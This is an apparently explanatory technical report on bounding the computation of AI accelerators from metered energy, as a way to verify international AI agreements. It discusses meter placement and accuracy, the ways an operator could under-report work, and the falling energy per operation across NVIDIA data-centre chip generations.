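# Energy use as an upper bound on the computation an AI accelerator can perform

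## How a power meter limits what a chip can have computed

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the matrix arithmetic used in machine learning, such as an NVIDIA data-centre GPU or a Google TPU. Every addition and multiplication uses a small amount of electrical energy, so the energy a chip drew over an hour limits how many operations it could have performed in that hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out ways to check compliance with AI treaties, suggests measuring chips' power for this purpose. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how well this works when the chip's owner is trying to hide work.

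Suppose an operator runs a chip and a verifier checks what the operator ran on it. The verifier distrusts the chip's software, activity counters and power sensor, and trusts only a meter on the supply cable. The verifier wants to use the meter's readings to find the largest number of operations the chip can have performed.

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip drawing 400 W uses 400 joules each second and 1.44 million joules in an hour. A single operation uses roughly a trillionth of a joule, or one picojoule, so picojoules per operation (pJ/op) is a convenient unit. An operation here means one addition or one multiplication, so a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) uses the same convention and warns that people use "compute" for both a number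 of operations and a number per second. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

The energy an operation uses and its speed depend on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number and how the chip interprets them. FP32 and FP16 are floating-point formats of 32 and 16 bits, and INT8 represents whole numbers in 8 bits. For the A100, a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA (2021) lists peak rates of 19.5 trillion operations per second in FP32, 312 trillion in FP16 and 624 trillion in INT8.

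### Where the power goes

A chip's circuits do their work by charging and discharging tiny capacitances as transistors switch. The power this takes follows a standard law:

switching power = α × C × V² × f

Here C is the total capacitance of the logic, α is the activity (the fraction of that capacitance that switches in a given clock cycle), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The rest is overhead power, which goes to leakage through idle transistors, memory refresh, clock distribution, and input and output. Switching power usually dominates in compute-heavy work (*Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, 2026), but overhead is still substantial. In *Energy Calculus*, Chowdhury, Chung and colleagues (2026) report that an idle A100 draws 40 to 60 W and a fully loaded one 300 to 400 W. They also broke down the energy use of one layer of a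 language model during training on two A100s. The layer used 3.32 joules over 4.32 milliseconds. About a sixth of that energy, 0.52 joules, was overhead that the two chips would have drawn whatever they were doing.

To get from power to energy per operation, divide by the operation rate. If the chip completes n operations per clock cycle, its rate is n × f, and

switching energy per operation = (α × C × V² × f) / (n × f) = α × C × V² / n

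At a fixed voltage, the switching energy needed for a given amount of work does not depend on the clock frequency. Halving the frequency halves the switching power but doubles the time the work takes. This helps the verifier, who cannot read the clock frequency from the meter.

Voltage does not cancel out of the energy per operation, and in practice it follows the clock. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that a GPU's user can choose the clock frequency but cannot directly choose the voltage, which the hardware lowers when the clock slows. A slower clock therefore reduces the energy per operation indirectly. Kimpson and colleagues, who could not vary the clock on the machine they used, estimate from device physics that voltage moves by about 10% either way around one volt, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of roughly 1.5 across that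 range.

In *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026) ran molecular-dynamics programs and a stress test on four NVIDIA GPU models at many clock settings. Power rose linearly with clock frequency up to a transition frequency, and faster above it. The linear stretch is consistent with the voltage staying at its lower limit, so that each extra cycle uses the same amount of energy. Above the transition, each extra cycle uses more. An operator who wants to use less energy per operation would therefore run the chip slowly.

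### The energy bound and the capacity bound

Call the lowest energy that one more operation can add, under any settings the operator can choose, the energy floor. At every moment the chip draws at least its least possible overhead power plus the floor times the operation rate. Add this up over the whole period and the metered energy E satisfies

E ≥ (least overhead energy) + (energy floor) × N

where N is the number of operations performed. Rearranging gives the energy bound:

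N ≤ (E − least overhead energy) / energy floor

The derivation does not require power to be a linear function of the operation rate. The inequality holds even if some operations use far more energy than the floor, or if activating parts of the chip uses extra energy. Kimpson and colleagues make the same point about their more elaborate bound, which requires only that added work never uses less energy than the floor.

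A second limit requires no meter at all. A chip cannot exceed its peak rate, so

N ≤ peak rate × time elapsed

This is the capacity bound. Both hold at once, and the verifier can use whichever is smaller.

An A100 that draws its full rated 400 W for one hour uses 1.44 million joules. At an assumed floor of 1 pJ/op, and ignoring overhead, that energy allows at most 1.44×10¹⁸ operations. The capacity bound for FP16, which is the peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second multiplied by the elapsed time, is lower at 1.12×10¹⁸, so the meter reading does not tighten the limit. Lower readings are more useful, as the table shows for the same hour and the same floor, in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

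| Average power | Energy bound, no overhead subtracted | Energy bound, 50 W subtracted | Capacity bound (FP16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 W | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| 300 W | 1.08 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 200 W | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.12 |
| 100 W | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.12 |

With 50 W of overhead, the meter starts to help once average power falls below 362 W. A low power reading can then rule out heavy computation. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for predicting GPU power, gives an example of a difference that running time alone does not show. Two matrix multiplications kept a GPU busy for about the same time, but one drew 54 W and the other 150 W because the first left many of the chip's processing units idle.

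A verifier who does not know which format the operator used has to assume the fastest one, INT8, which doubles the capacity bound to 2.25×10¹⁸ operations. INT8 operations also use less energy. With a floor near 0.5 pJ/op, about what Kimpson and colleagues measured for INT8, the energy bound at 400 W rises to roughly 2.9×10¹⁸. This is above the capacity bound, so a meter reading at full power again does not lower the limit.

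A record of power over time can give a slightly tighter bound than the total energy. Suppose the chip drew 400 W for half an hour and 50 W for the next half-hour. With a floor of 1 pJ per operation and no overhead subtracted, the hour's total energy allows 0.81×10¹⁸ operations. But the chip's FP16 peak limits the first half-hour to 0.56×10¹⁸, and the second half-hour's energy allows only 0.09×10¹⁸, so the sum is 0.65×10¹⁸. The gain comes entirely from applying the capacity bound separately to each period. Kimpson and colleagues show that if energy per operation and overhead can vary freely and no capacity limit applies, the power record gives no more information about the number of operations than the total energy does.

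### Why the floor has to be a marginal cost

Calculating an upper bound on a chip's computation requires the marginal energy per operation, which is the extra energy that one more operation adds. The easiest measurement is to run a known workload and divide the metered energy by the number of operations, but this gives the average energy per operation, which is higher because it includes a share of the overhead.

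Suppose a chip has 100 W of overhead and uses another 1 pJ for each operation. At 200 trillion operations per second it draws 300 W, an average of 1.5 pJ/op, which a verifier adopts as the minimum energy per operation. The operator then runs the chip at 300 trillion operations per second for an hour, drawing 400 W and performing 1.08×10¹⁸ operations. Dividing the full 1.44 million joules by 1.5 pJ/op gives 0.96×10¹⁸, which is already too low. If the verifier also subtracts the overhead, as the formula for the energy bound requires, the result is 0.72×10¹⁸, a third below the true count. The verifier has counted the overhead twice, once by subtracting it and once by including it in the 1.5 pJ/op figure.

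Tuning a chip for efficiency does not remove the problem. A faster clock spreads the overhead across more operations, but a higher voltage makes each operation use more energy, so the setting that minimises average energy is a compromise. In the model of Afzal and colleagues, for work whose speed rises in step with the clock, this setting is never below the transition frequency, whereas the marginal energy per operation is lowest below it. They found that an A100 running one of the molecular-dynamics programs used the least energy at 990 MHz, although its clock goes down to 210 MHz.

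To measure the marginal energy per operation, Kimpson and colleagues fixed the length of the measurement window, ran more and more operations within it, and took the slope of energy against operations. Each added operation replaces idle time, when the chip would have drawn power anyway, so the slope excludes that power. Their average energy per operation was about 50% higher than the marginal energy for the same operations.

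### Bounds, estimates and two ways of counting

The same formula can give an estimate or a bound, depending on its inputs. Desislavov and colleagues divide a chip's peak rate by its rated power to get operations per joule, and consider the result accurate enough for studying trends. For the A100, this gives 1.28 pJ/op, which is a fair guess at the energy an operation uses on a busy chip but too high to serve as a lower bound. At 300 W for an hour, it implies 0.84×10¹⁸ operations, while the chip in the table could have performed 0.90×10¹⁸. Lee and colleagues predict the power of NVIDIA GPUs of the A100's generation with an average error of about 8%. That is accurate enough for planning a data centre, but it gives a verifier no guarantee because the prediction can be too high or too low.

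An upper bound on a chip's computation is still valid if it is far too high. *Power and Energy-efficiency Roofline Model for GPUs* (2018) models a GPU's energy use as an amount per operation, plus an amount per byte moved, plus a constant. A verifier can safely leave out the term for bytes moved, because doing so only overstates how much arithmetic the energy could have supported. The bound will be loose, however, whenever the chip spends much of its energy moving data. *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports this pattern in a model of Apple's AI hardware. The model's predictions are close when a workload approaches the hardware's limits. Elsewhere they fall below the true energy, sometimes by large factors, because the basic model omits a fixed overhead for each call to the chip. These underestimates would be a defect in a battery life forecast,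 but a verifier could accept them because they only loosen the upper bound.

The bound covers the operations that the hardware executes, but AI developers often report a different count. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model FLOPs, the operations that one pass of training requires regardless of implementation, from hardware FLOPs, the operations the chip performs. The two differ because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again when training needs them. Recomputing all of them takes an extra forward pass through the model, which adds about a third more operations. The paper's selective method, which recomputes only some of them, adds 2.7% for a model of GPT-3's size.

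Published figures tend to follow the algorithmic count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, excludes recomputation, and omits the core of the attention calculation, which it puts at about 2% of the total. By that count, the main training run reached 21% of the chips' peak rate. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition. The difference between the algorithmic and hardware counts does not harm the verifier, because a ceiling on what the hardware executed is also a ceiling on the algorithm's operations, provided the chip carries out every operation the algorithm calls for. Estimating the energy a meter should show from a developer's count requires adding the recomputation back.

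### What the argument takes as given

The energy bound rests on an honest meter that covers every supply path, a known energy floor and a known least overhead.

The meter is the easiest of these to address. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot forge the reading and that random noise averages out over a long window. A steady error would not average out. Chowdhury and colleagues note that energy figures reported by software can be off by 5% in either direction. Those figures also come from equipment the operator controls. Measuring all of the chip's power matters as much as measuring it accurately, because a second power feed or a battery charged beforehand would power operations that the meter never registers.

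The floor, the least energy an operation can take, is harder to establish. It has to hold for every format, voltage and set of input values the operator might choose, all of which can change the energy used by a large amount. Multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying ordinary numbers. Fetching data from distant memory takes more energy than fetching it from nearby; Lee and colleagues measured 197 W and 236 W for two similar multiplications that differed in how often their data was in the chip's cache. A laboratory can only measure operations that someone thought to try, so the lowest energy it finds may still be above the true floor, which would make the limit on computation too low. If the true floor is half the assumed one, the chip could have done twice as much computation as the limit allows.

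Overhead is easier to handle, because a verifier who knows nothing about it can subtract zero and still have a valid bound. Subtracting the power of an idle chip is riskier, because the operator controls the fans, the clocks and the idle states. For that reason, Kimpson and colleagues treat overhead as a range and do not subtract a fixed baseline. Subtracting too much matters most when the reading is low. If a verifier subtracts 60 W when the true overhead is 40 W, a reading of 400 W leaves 340 W instead of 360 W, which is about 6% too low. At 80 W, the same mistake leaves 20 W instead of 40 W, so the bound leaves out half of what the chip could have computed.

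## The 2025 proposal to meter AI chips under an international agreement

In July 2025 Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and three colleagues published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND. It concerns large-scale computation, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months, and assumes the operator may be a government determined to cheat.

Under the proposal, the operator declares the work its chips have done. The verifier has to check that the declarations are true, that the declared work complies with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no secret data centres. Power meters mainly help to detect undeclared work in known data centres. They cannot show what a computation was for or reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

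Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that if one fails the others can still catch a violation. One layer uses security features built into the AI chips. Two use equipment outside the chips: network taps, which record data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which include power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

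A verifier that distrusts the chips can buy external sensors from a supplier it trusts and add them to existing hardware, whereas fixing weak security inside the chips could mean replacing millions of them. External monitoring is less precise, and Baker and colleagues consider it most suitable where a small share of undeclared computation would not matter much. They expect this to be the case mainly in the early years of an agreement, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability.

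### Comparing declared work with metered work

The verifier adds up the declared work and compares it with a total derived from the meters. Trusted chips re-run random segments of the declared work to check that it happened as described. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the total, the metered chips could have done little undeclared work.

The simplest total to measure is chip-hours, the number of hours for which chips were active. A meter only has to show whether a chip was busy. The verifier then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

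chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose an operator declares a training run of 10²¹ operations on A100s, whose FP16 peak is 312 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, the run takes about 1,780 chip-hours. If the meters show 2,500 active chip-hours, the operator has about 720 left to explain. But if the run actually reached 60% utilisation, it took only 1,480 chip-hours, and the operator can pass off 300 chip-hours of other work as part of it. The verifier therefore has to assume the highest utilisation the operator could have reached. This is hard to estimate, since utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, the hardware and the software.

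The second method uses the meter to estimate the operations themselves.

### From power to operations

To estimate the total number of operations, Baker and colleagues multiply power by energy efficiency at each moment and add up the results:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

Here P is the measured power and η is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. The paper calls η operations per watt, but power added up over time gives joules. The verifier cannot measure η directly. Baker and colleagues suggest inferring it from the chip's power draw, temperature, active hours and wear, the available cooling, and measurements on reference chips. They also mention magnetic sensors as a possible source.

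Suppose a chip draws 300 W for twelve hours at 0.8 trillion operations per joule, then 150 W for another twelve hours at 0.2 trillion, because it spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. A verifier would count 10.4×10¹⁸ operations in the first half of the day and 1.3×10¹⁸ in the second. If the operator had instead slowed the clock in the second half and kept the chip doing arithmetic at 0.8 trillion operations per joule, the power reading would still be 150 W. But the chip would perform 5.2×10¹⁸ operations in those twelve hours, four times as many as the verifier counted.

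Baker and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency has a complex relationship with power. Besides the number format and the values of the numbers, efficiency depends on how much arithmetic the workload does for each byte it moves through memory, input and output, and on how well the chip shuts off unused parts to limit leakage. Cooling and the weather also affect how fast the chip can run. Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3.

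Baker and colleagues suggest making the problem manageable by assuming that the operator gets as much useful computation as possible out of each chip, within the limits on power and temperature, and avoids leakage where this can be done without slowing the chip. Tests on reference chips could then show what efficiency to expect for a given type of workload. The verifier could offer engineering help to operators who fall short. Some honest operators would still break the assumption, for example by accepting lower throughput to answer users faster.

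A dishonest operator is a bigger problem. The assumption is that the operator wants the most output per chip, but an operator trying to hide work from a power meter wants the most operations per joule, which favours a slow clock and a low voltage. An estimate based on ordinary commercial behaviour could therefore be too low in exactly the cases the verifier cares about. The safe choice is to set η at the highest value that any settings allow, which is one divided by the energy floor. The integral then becomes the metered energy divided by the floor. This is the energy bound with no overhead subtracted, which is looser than the estimate but doesn't depend on the operator's motives.

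Baker and colleagues hope that the estimate can be accurate once the verifier knows the type of workload. Without that knowledge, the meter's readings may fit several possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running one. They describe how an operator could exploit this ambiguity. Suppose one server's readings are consistent with either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server's with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but it actually ran B on the first and A on the second, completing 200 of each. Half of its work is therefore undeclared. Baker and colleagues would counter this by accepting only efficient combinations, meaning those in which no other assignment of work to servers would have produced more.

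Recomputation creates another gap between metered and declared work, because it uses energy but operators may leave it out of their declarations. If recomputation adds a third to an honest operator's operations and the verifier does not allow for it, the declarations account for only three quarters of the total. If the verifier does allow for it, an operator who avoids recomputation can hide undeclared work equal to a third of what it declared. The strictest remedy in the paper is to forbid recomputation, which would make training considerably less efficient. Running a finished model normally involves no recomputation, so the method suits that work better.

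### Where and when to measure

A verifier could meter single chips, whole servers or an entire building. Baker and colleagues favour finer measurement for accuracy but point out that it is harder to implement. A few standard electricity meters can cover a data centre, while measuring each chip precisely may require redesigning the server to fit a device between every chip and its power supply. Across the industry this could mean millions of devices, although metering each server rack instead would take far fewer.

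The bound is less accurate when the meter also measures other equipment. Suppose a server with eight A100s draws 4,000 W, and the verifier knows only that its processors, fans and network equipment use between 600 and 1,000 W. To keep the bound valid, the verifier can subtract no more than 600 W, leaving 3,400 W for the chips. If the other equipment actually used 1,000 W, the chips drew only 3,000 W. The verifier still has to treat the extra 400 W, the full rated power of another A100, as possible computation.

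The meter also has to take readings at times the operator cannot exploit. If it took one reading every hour on the hour, the operator could slow the chips just beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest either regular readings too frequent for the operator to slow the chips for each one, or readings at random times. Random readings introduce a sampling error into the average. For a chip that spends half its time at 50 W and half at 400 W, the standard error is 17.5 W with 100 random readings and 1.75 W with 10,000. A meter that adds up energy continuously, like the one in a house, has no sampling error.

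The verifier needs tamper-evident enclosures, cameras, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. It can also compare the metered power with the building's cooling equipment and heat output. The operator will worry that a foreign-made sensor could spy on its work or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose sensors that have no internet connection and use simple, openly published designs that both sides have vetted. The operator could take apart a random sample of the sensors, and inspectors could read the logs on site under supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. Suitable sensors may not exist yet, and the paper lists both their design and the modelling of workloads among its open problems.

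### How other proposals use power readings

The best-known earlier scheme, proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), relies on chip firmware instead of a power meter. The firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the neural network weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the operator would supply training records showing how it produced each saved set of weights. Monitoring of the chip supply chain would prevent the operator from using chips that inspectors didn't know about. This scheme could reveal much more than a power reading, including what data the operator trained on. However, it depends on firmware that the operator cannot subvert, and Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

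Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a form of chip-hour accounting in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. They also discuss using power to recognise the type of work a chip is doing, but consider this "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because the verifier could then collect power readings from workloads it had identified. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a short account of the same research, is more optimistic about such access and expects it to make external monitoring much more effective. But it warns that indirect methods are hard to make robust against an operator trying to defeat them.

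*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists power measurement among the methods for checking how chips are used. According to the commentary, monitoring power, heat and network traffic from a data centre's perimeter can provide "some clues", but reasonable assurance would probably also require some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips.

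Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these schemes in a taxonomy, *How to Catch a GPU*, and found that four use off-chip verification, including the work of Baker and colleagues. They judge that known facilities can be controlled, partly because a verifier who remains unsure can have the chips switched off. They leave open whether off-chip methods could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

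Five of the eight proposals also use power consumption to find secret data centres. The evidence comes from an electricity company's records, and Koopmanschap and Barten show that it weakens quickly as sites get smaller. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 NVIDIA H100s, the successor to the A100, draws about 10 MW around the clock. This shows up in the records, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A site a hundredth of that size draws about 100 kW and is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. A meter on a declared chip does not have this problem, because the verifier already knows where the chip is.

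### The chip's own sensor

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already measure their own power use, so the cheapest option would be to use those readings. Current flows through a shunt, which is a resistor of very low, known resistance, and a monitoring circuit calculates the current from the voltage across it. NVIDIA's driver software then reports the result.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked the power readings of some of them against an external meter. They found an error of roughly 5% in either direction, or 35 W on a chip drawing 700 W, although NVIDIA's documentation gives the accuracy as within 5 W. The error comes from the manufacturing tolerance of the shunt, so it is steady for any one chip and does not shrink with longer measurement. Across thousands of chips the errors might cancel out, but a verifier can't rely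 on this if the operator chooses which chips to install.

A larger problem is that the A100's sensor averages power over only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. Yang and colleagues ran the same short program four times in succession and got readings from 80 to 200 W. When they measured the energy of nine ordinary workloads from single runs on two GPU models, the error averaged 39% and reached 70%. They reduced the average error to about 5% by repeating each workload, inserting short delays so that the sensor sampled different parts of it, and discarding readings from the start of the run.

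Those corrections assume a cooperative user. If an operator made a chip draw 100 W during the 25 milliseconds that the sensor covers and 400 W the rest of the time, the sensor would report 100 W while the true average was 325 W. Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to choose when the sensor's window opens or to synchronise with it, so the operator would have to find its timing by trial and error.

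The operator could cheat more easily by altering the readings in software, since it controls the computer that reports them, or by altering the sensor. Yang and colleagues mention that overclocking enthusiasts bridge the shunt with another conductor so that their GPUs can exceed the manufacturer's power limit. This lowers the resistance, so the same current produces a smaller voltage and the sensor reads too low. Halving the resistance would roughly halve the reading.

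### A meter on the card's supply

With an external meter on the cables between the power supply and the GPU, the verifier does not have to trust the chip or its software. The verifier still has to open the server, install the meter and make sure nobody bypasses it.

The meter must also cover every connection that supplies power to the card. A plug-in GPU draws most of its power through cables, but its slot on the motherboard can supply up to 75 W more. Yang and colleagues used an adapter to route the slot's power through their meter. Even then, they did not measure a separate 3.3-volt supply that can deliver up to 10 W.

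Their meter sampled 5,000 times a second, so it missed far less of the timing than the built-in sensor. It was rated accurate to within 0.1 volts and 0.5 amps. On a 12-volt supply carrying 400 W, these tolerances add up to about 9 W, or a little over 2%. At 50 W they add up to about 6 W, or 13%. The percentage error is therefore largest at low power, where the energy bound is most useful. The meter can also miss 10 W, so a card that appears to draw 50 W could be drawing 66 W. At an energy floor of 1 pJ/op, the extra 16 W would support 16 trillion operations per second, about 5% of an A100's FP16 peak.

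Energy readings also depend on where the power is measured. ESAIL, the Energy-Efficient Systems and AI Lab at Heidelberg University, compared an AMD graphics card's own sensor with an external meter accurate to about 3%. The card's sensor read about 20 W lower. When the lab trained a small image-recognition model for one pass through its data, the two energy totals differed by 11.7%. For a model that used memory more heavily, they differed by 15.9% on average. ESAIL attributes the gap largely to the external meter's wider coverage, which includes energy lost in the circuits that convert the supply to the chip's voltage.

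A verifier choosing the energy floor has to consider where the floor and the energy use are each measured. Suppose a laboratory measures a floor of 1 pJ/op at the card's supply cable, and 10% of that energy is lost in conversion before it reaches the chip. Applying that floor to a sensor that measures only what reaches the chip would make the limit on computation 10% too low. Measuring the floor at the chip and the energy at the cable is safe, because the extra losses only loosen the limit.

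### Meters on the rack or the building

A meter further from the chips is easier to install and leaves the servers untouched. It also measures all the power a card draws, including from the 3.3-volt supply that an external card meter can miss. But it measures everything else in the rack or building too, and the uncertainty about how much power that other equipment uses can easily exceed the meter's error.

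A meter would not record electricity from a power source on the chips' side of it. A generator or a bank of batteries on the premises could bypass a building meter this way, and a cable from another rack could bypass a rack meter. The verifier therefore has to trust that its inspectors have found every such source.

| Meter | Accuracy | What the verifier must trust | What the meter can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
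| Chip's own sensor | About 5% under steady load; up to 70% for the energy of a single run | The chip, its software and the unaltered sensor | 75 of every 100 milliseconds on the A100 |
| Meter on the card's supply | About 2–3% at high power; worse at low power | The meter and its seals inside the server | The motherboard slot without an adapter; a 3.3-volt supply of up to 10 W |
| Meter on the rack or building | Depends mainly on how much other equipment draws | The meter and the inspection of the wiring | Generators, batteries and cables that bypass it |

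### Why stored energy affects timing more than totals

Capacitors between the meter and the chip store small amounts of energy. When the chip suddenly needs more power, they supply some of it and recharge afterwards. As a result, in ESAIL's measurements, the card's own sensor showed rapid jumps in power while the external meter showed a much smoother line. This smoothing removes detail that a verifier might want for recognising workloads.

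The total is much less affected, because energy is conserved. Over any period,

energy used = metered energy + stored energy at the start − stored energy at the end

The metered total can therefore be lower than the energy used, but never by more than the store can hold, however long the period. If the capacitors on a card hold one joule and the chip draws 400 W, the chip uses 1.44 million joules in an hour, and less than a millionth of that could go unmetered.

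A one-kilowatt-hour battery holds much more, 3.6 million joules, which is enough to run the same chip for two and a half hours without drawing power through the meter. If the verifier looked only at a single hour, the operator could charge the battery beforehand and hide all of that hour's computation. But over 30 days of continuous running, the chip uses about a billion joules, and the battery can hide at most 0.35% of them. Recharging the battery through the meter doesn't raise this limit, because the meter records the energy going in. The limit no longer holds if the operator can charge the battery elsewhere or swap it for a full one, since each full charge or swap adds another 3.6 million joules that the meter doesn't record.

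## Ten years of NVIDIA data-centre chips and the falling cost of an operation

The energy floor for an operation depends on the chip. The A100 went on sale in 2020, and NVIDIA has since released three newer generations that do the same arithmetic for less energy. A verifier who applies the A100's floor to a newer chip will therefore underestimate how much that chip can compute.

The easiest way to compare chip generations is to divide each chip's rated power by its published peak rate, though the result is too high to serve as a lower bound on energy per operation. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether companies should store AI-generated images or regenerate them on request, reports this figure for several chips. It uses dense 16-bit rates, which don't count multiplications by zero that a chip can skip. The P100 of 2016 comes to 14.14 pJ/op, the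 A100 to 1.28 and the B200 of 2024 to 0.44. For the H100, released between the A100 and the B200, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 700 W, or 0.70 pJ/op.

The figure for Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 chip, is less certain because NVIDIA lists a dense FP16 peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second but no power rating for the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, NVIDIA raised the rating from 1.8 kW to 2.3 kW. Hashrate Index, an industry blog, describes these as two power profiles of the same chip. Dividing power by the peak rate gives 0.45 pJ/op at 1.8 kW and 0.58 pJ/op at 2.3 kW. The first figure may be too low, since a chip limited to 1.8 kW might not reach the full peak rate. NVIDIA also states that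 a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which leaves 2.5 kW for each chip and its share of the other equipment. This is consistent with either rating.

The last column of the table shows the energy needed for 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI models. On an A100, 10²⁶ operations at 1.28 pJ each take 1.28×10¹⁴ joules. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 3.6×10¹² joules, so this is about 36 GWh.

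| Chip | Year | Data-sheet quotient, 16-bit (pJ/op) | Energy for 10²⁶ operations (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA P100 | 2016 | 14.14 | 393 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 2020 | 1.28 | 36 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 0.70 | 19 |
| Meta MTIA | by 2024 | 0.48 | 13 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2024 | 0.44 | 12 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 0.45–0.58 | 12.5–16 |

The energies in the table are for chips running at their peak rate and rated power throughout. At that rate, 10,000 B200s would need 51 days. A chip that drew its rated power but reached only half its peak rate would use twice as much energy.

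### How fast the cost is falling

Zheng and colleagues fitted a trend to the GPUs they studied and found that the energy per 16-bit operation fell by about 31% a year. Energy per operation fell faster, by about 42% a year, at the lowest precision that each chip's matrix units support. This was because newer chips added shorter number formats, which need less circuitry for each operation.

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a similar rate for leading GPUs and TPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. Getting 40% more operations from each joule means using 29% less energy for each operation, since 1/1.4 is 0.71. The MTIA figure in the table comes from the same analysis, in which Meta's chip is more energy-efficient than the H100. Zheng and colleagues took their GPUs from Epoch AI's database, so the close match between the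 two rates is weaker evidence than a match between independent datasets would be.

An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the energy efficiency of machine-learning GPUs doubled every 3.0 years, so energy per operation fell by about 21% a year. Most of the difference comes from the number format. Ho and colleagues describe the older analysis as covering 32-bit arithmetic, which benefits much less from matrix units.

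A single yearly rate also hides how uneven the progress has been. The quotient fell elevenfold from the P100 to the A100, or 45% a year. Over the next four years, from the A100 to the B200, it fell by a factor of only 2.9, or 23% a year. Rubin is no better than the B200 at 16 bits and may be worse. Its gains are at lower precision. At 1.8 kW, its dense peak of 17,500 trillion operations per second in FP8 works out at 0.10 pJ/op, and its peak of 35,000 trillion in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, at 0.05 pJ/op.

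### Where the gains come from

Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the progress to more transistors, better manufacturing and chip designs specialised for AI. The model that Ho and colleagues built shows how these reduce the energy of an operation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × V²)

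The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, and the second is the energy used to charge the wires between them, where V is the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues think the wires now use more energy than the transistors.

Smaller transistors use less energy to switch and sit closer together, so the wires between them are shorter. Lowering the voltage saves even more energy, because the energy used by the wires depends on the square of the voltage. But a wire's capacitance per unit length has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, and in its roadmap the industry expects no improvement over the next 15 years.

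Ho and colleagues report that the same roadmap projects transistor spacing to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and supply voltage to fall from about 0.7 V today to 0.6 V. If wire length shrinks in step with the spacing, the energy used by each wire falls to 0.79 × (0.6/0.7)², or 0.58, of its present value. This 42% saving would take roughly 15 years, whereas Zheng and colleagues found a 31% saving in a single year. If the roadmap is right, most of any future gain has to come from using fewer wires and transistors for each operation.

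There is room to reduce the number of transistors used per operation. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each FP16 operation it can complete in one clock cycle. Ho and colleagues estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800. Much of the H100 does other work, such as arithmetic in other formats, but even if only a third of its transistors serve FP16, it uses about ten times as many per operation as the bare multiplier needs.

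Some of this overhead comes from control logic, the circuits that fetch an instruction, decode it and direct data to the right place. An ordinary processor repeats this work for every few operations. A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which spreads the control energy over many operations. NVIDIA introduced matrix units in the generation between the P100 and the A100, which helps explain why the quotient fell so far between those two chips.

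Moving data is the remaining large use of energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic of one FP16 operation takes about 0.15 pJ, roughly a fifth of the H100's quotient. Sending a single bit across the chip takes 0.6 pJ, and reading one from main memory takes about 5 pJ. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 pJ, about as much energy as the arithmetic of 500 operations.

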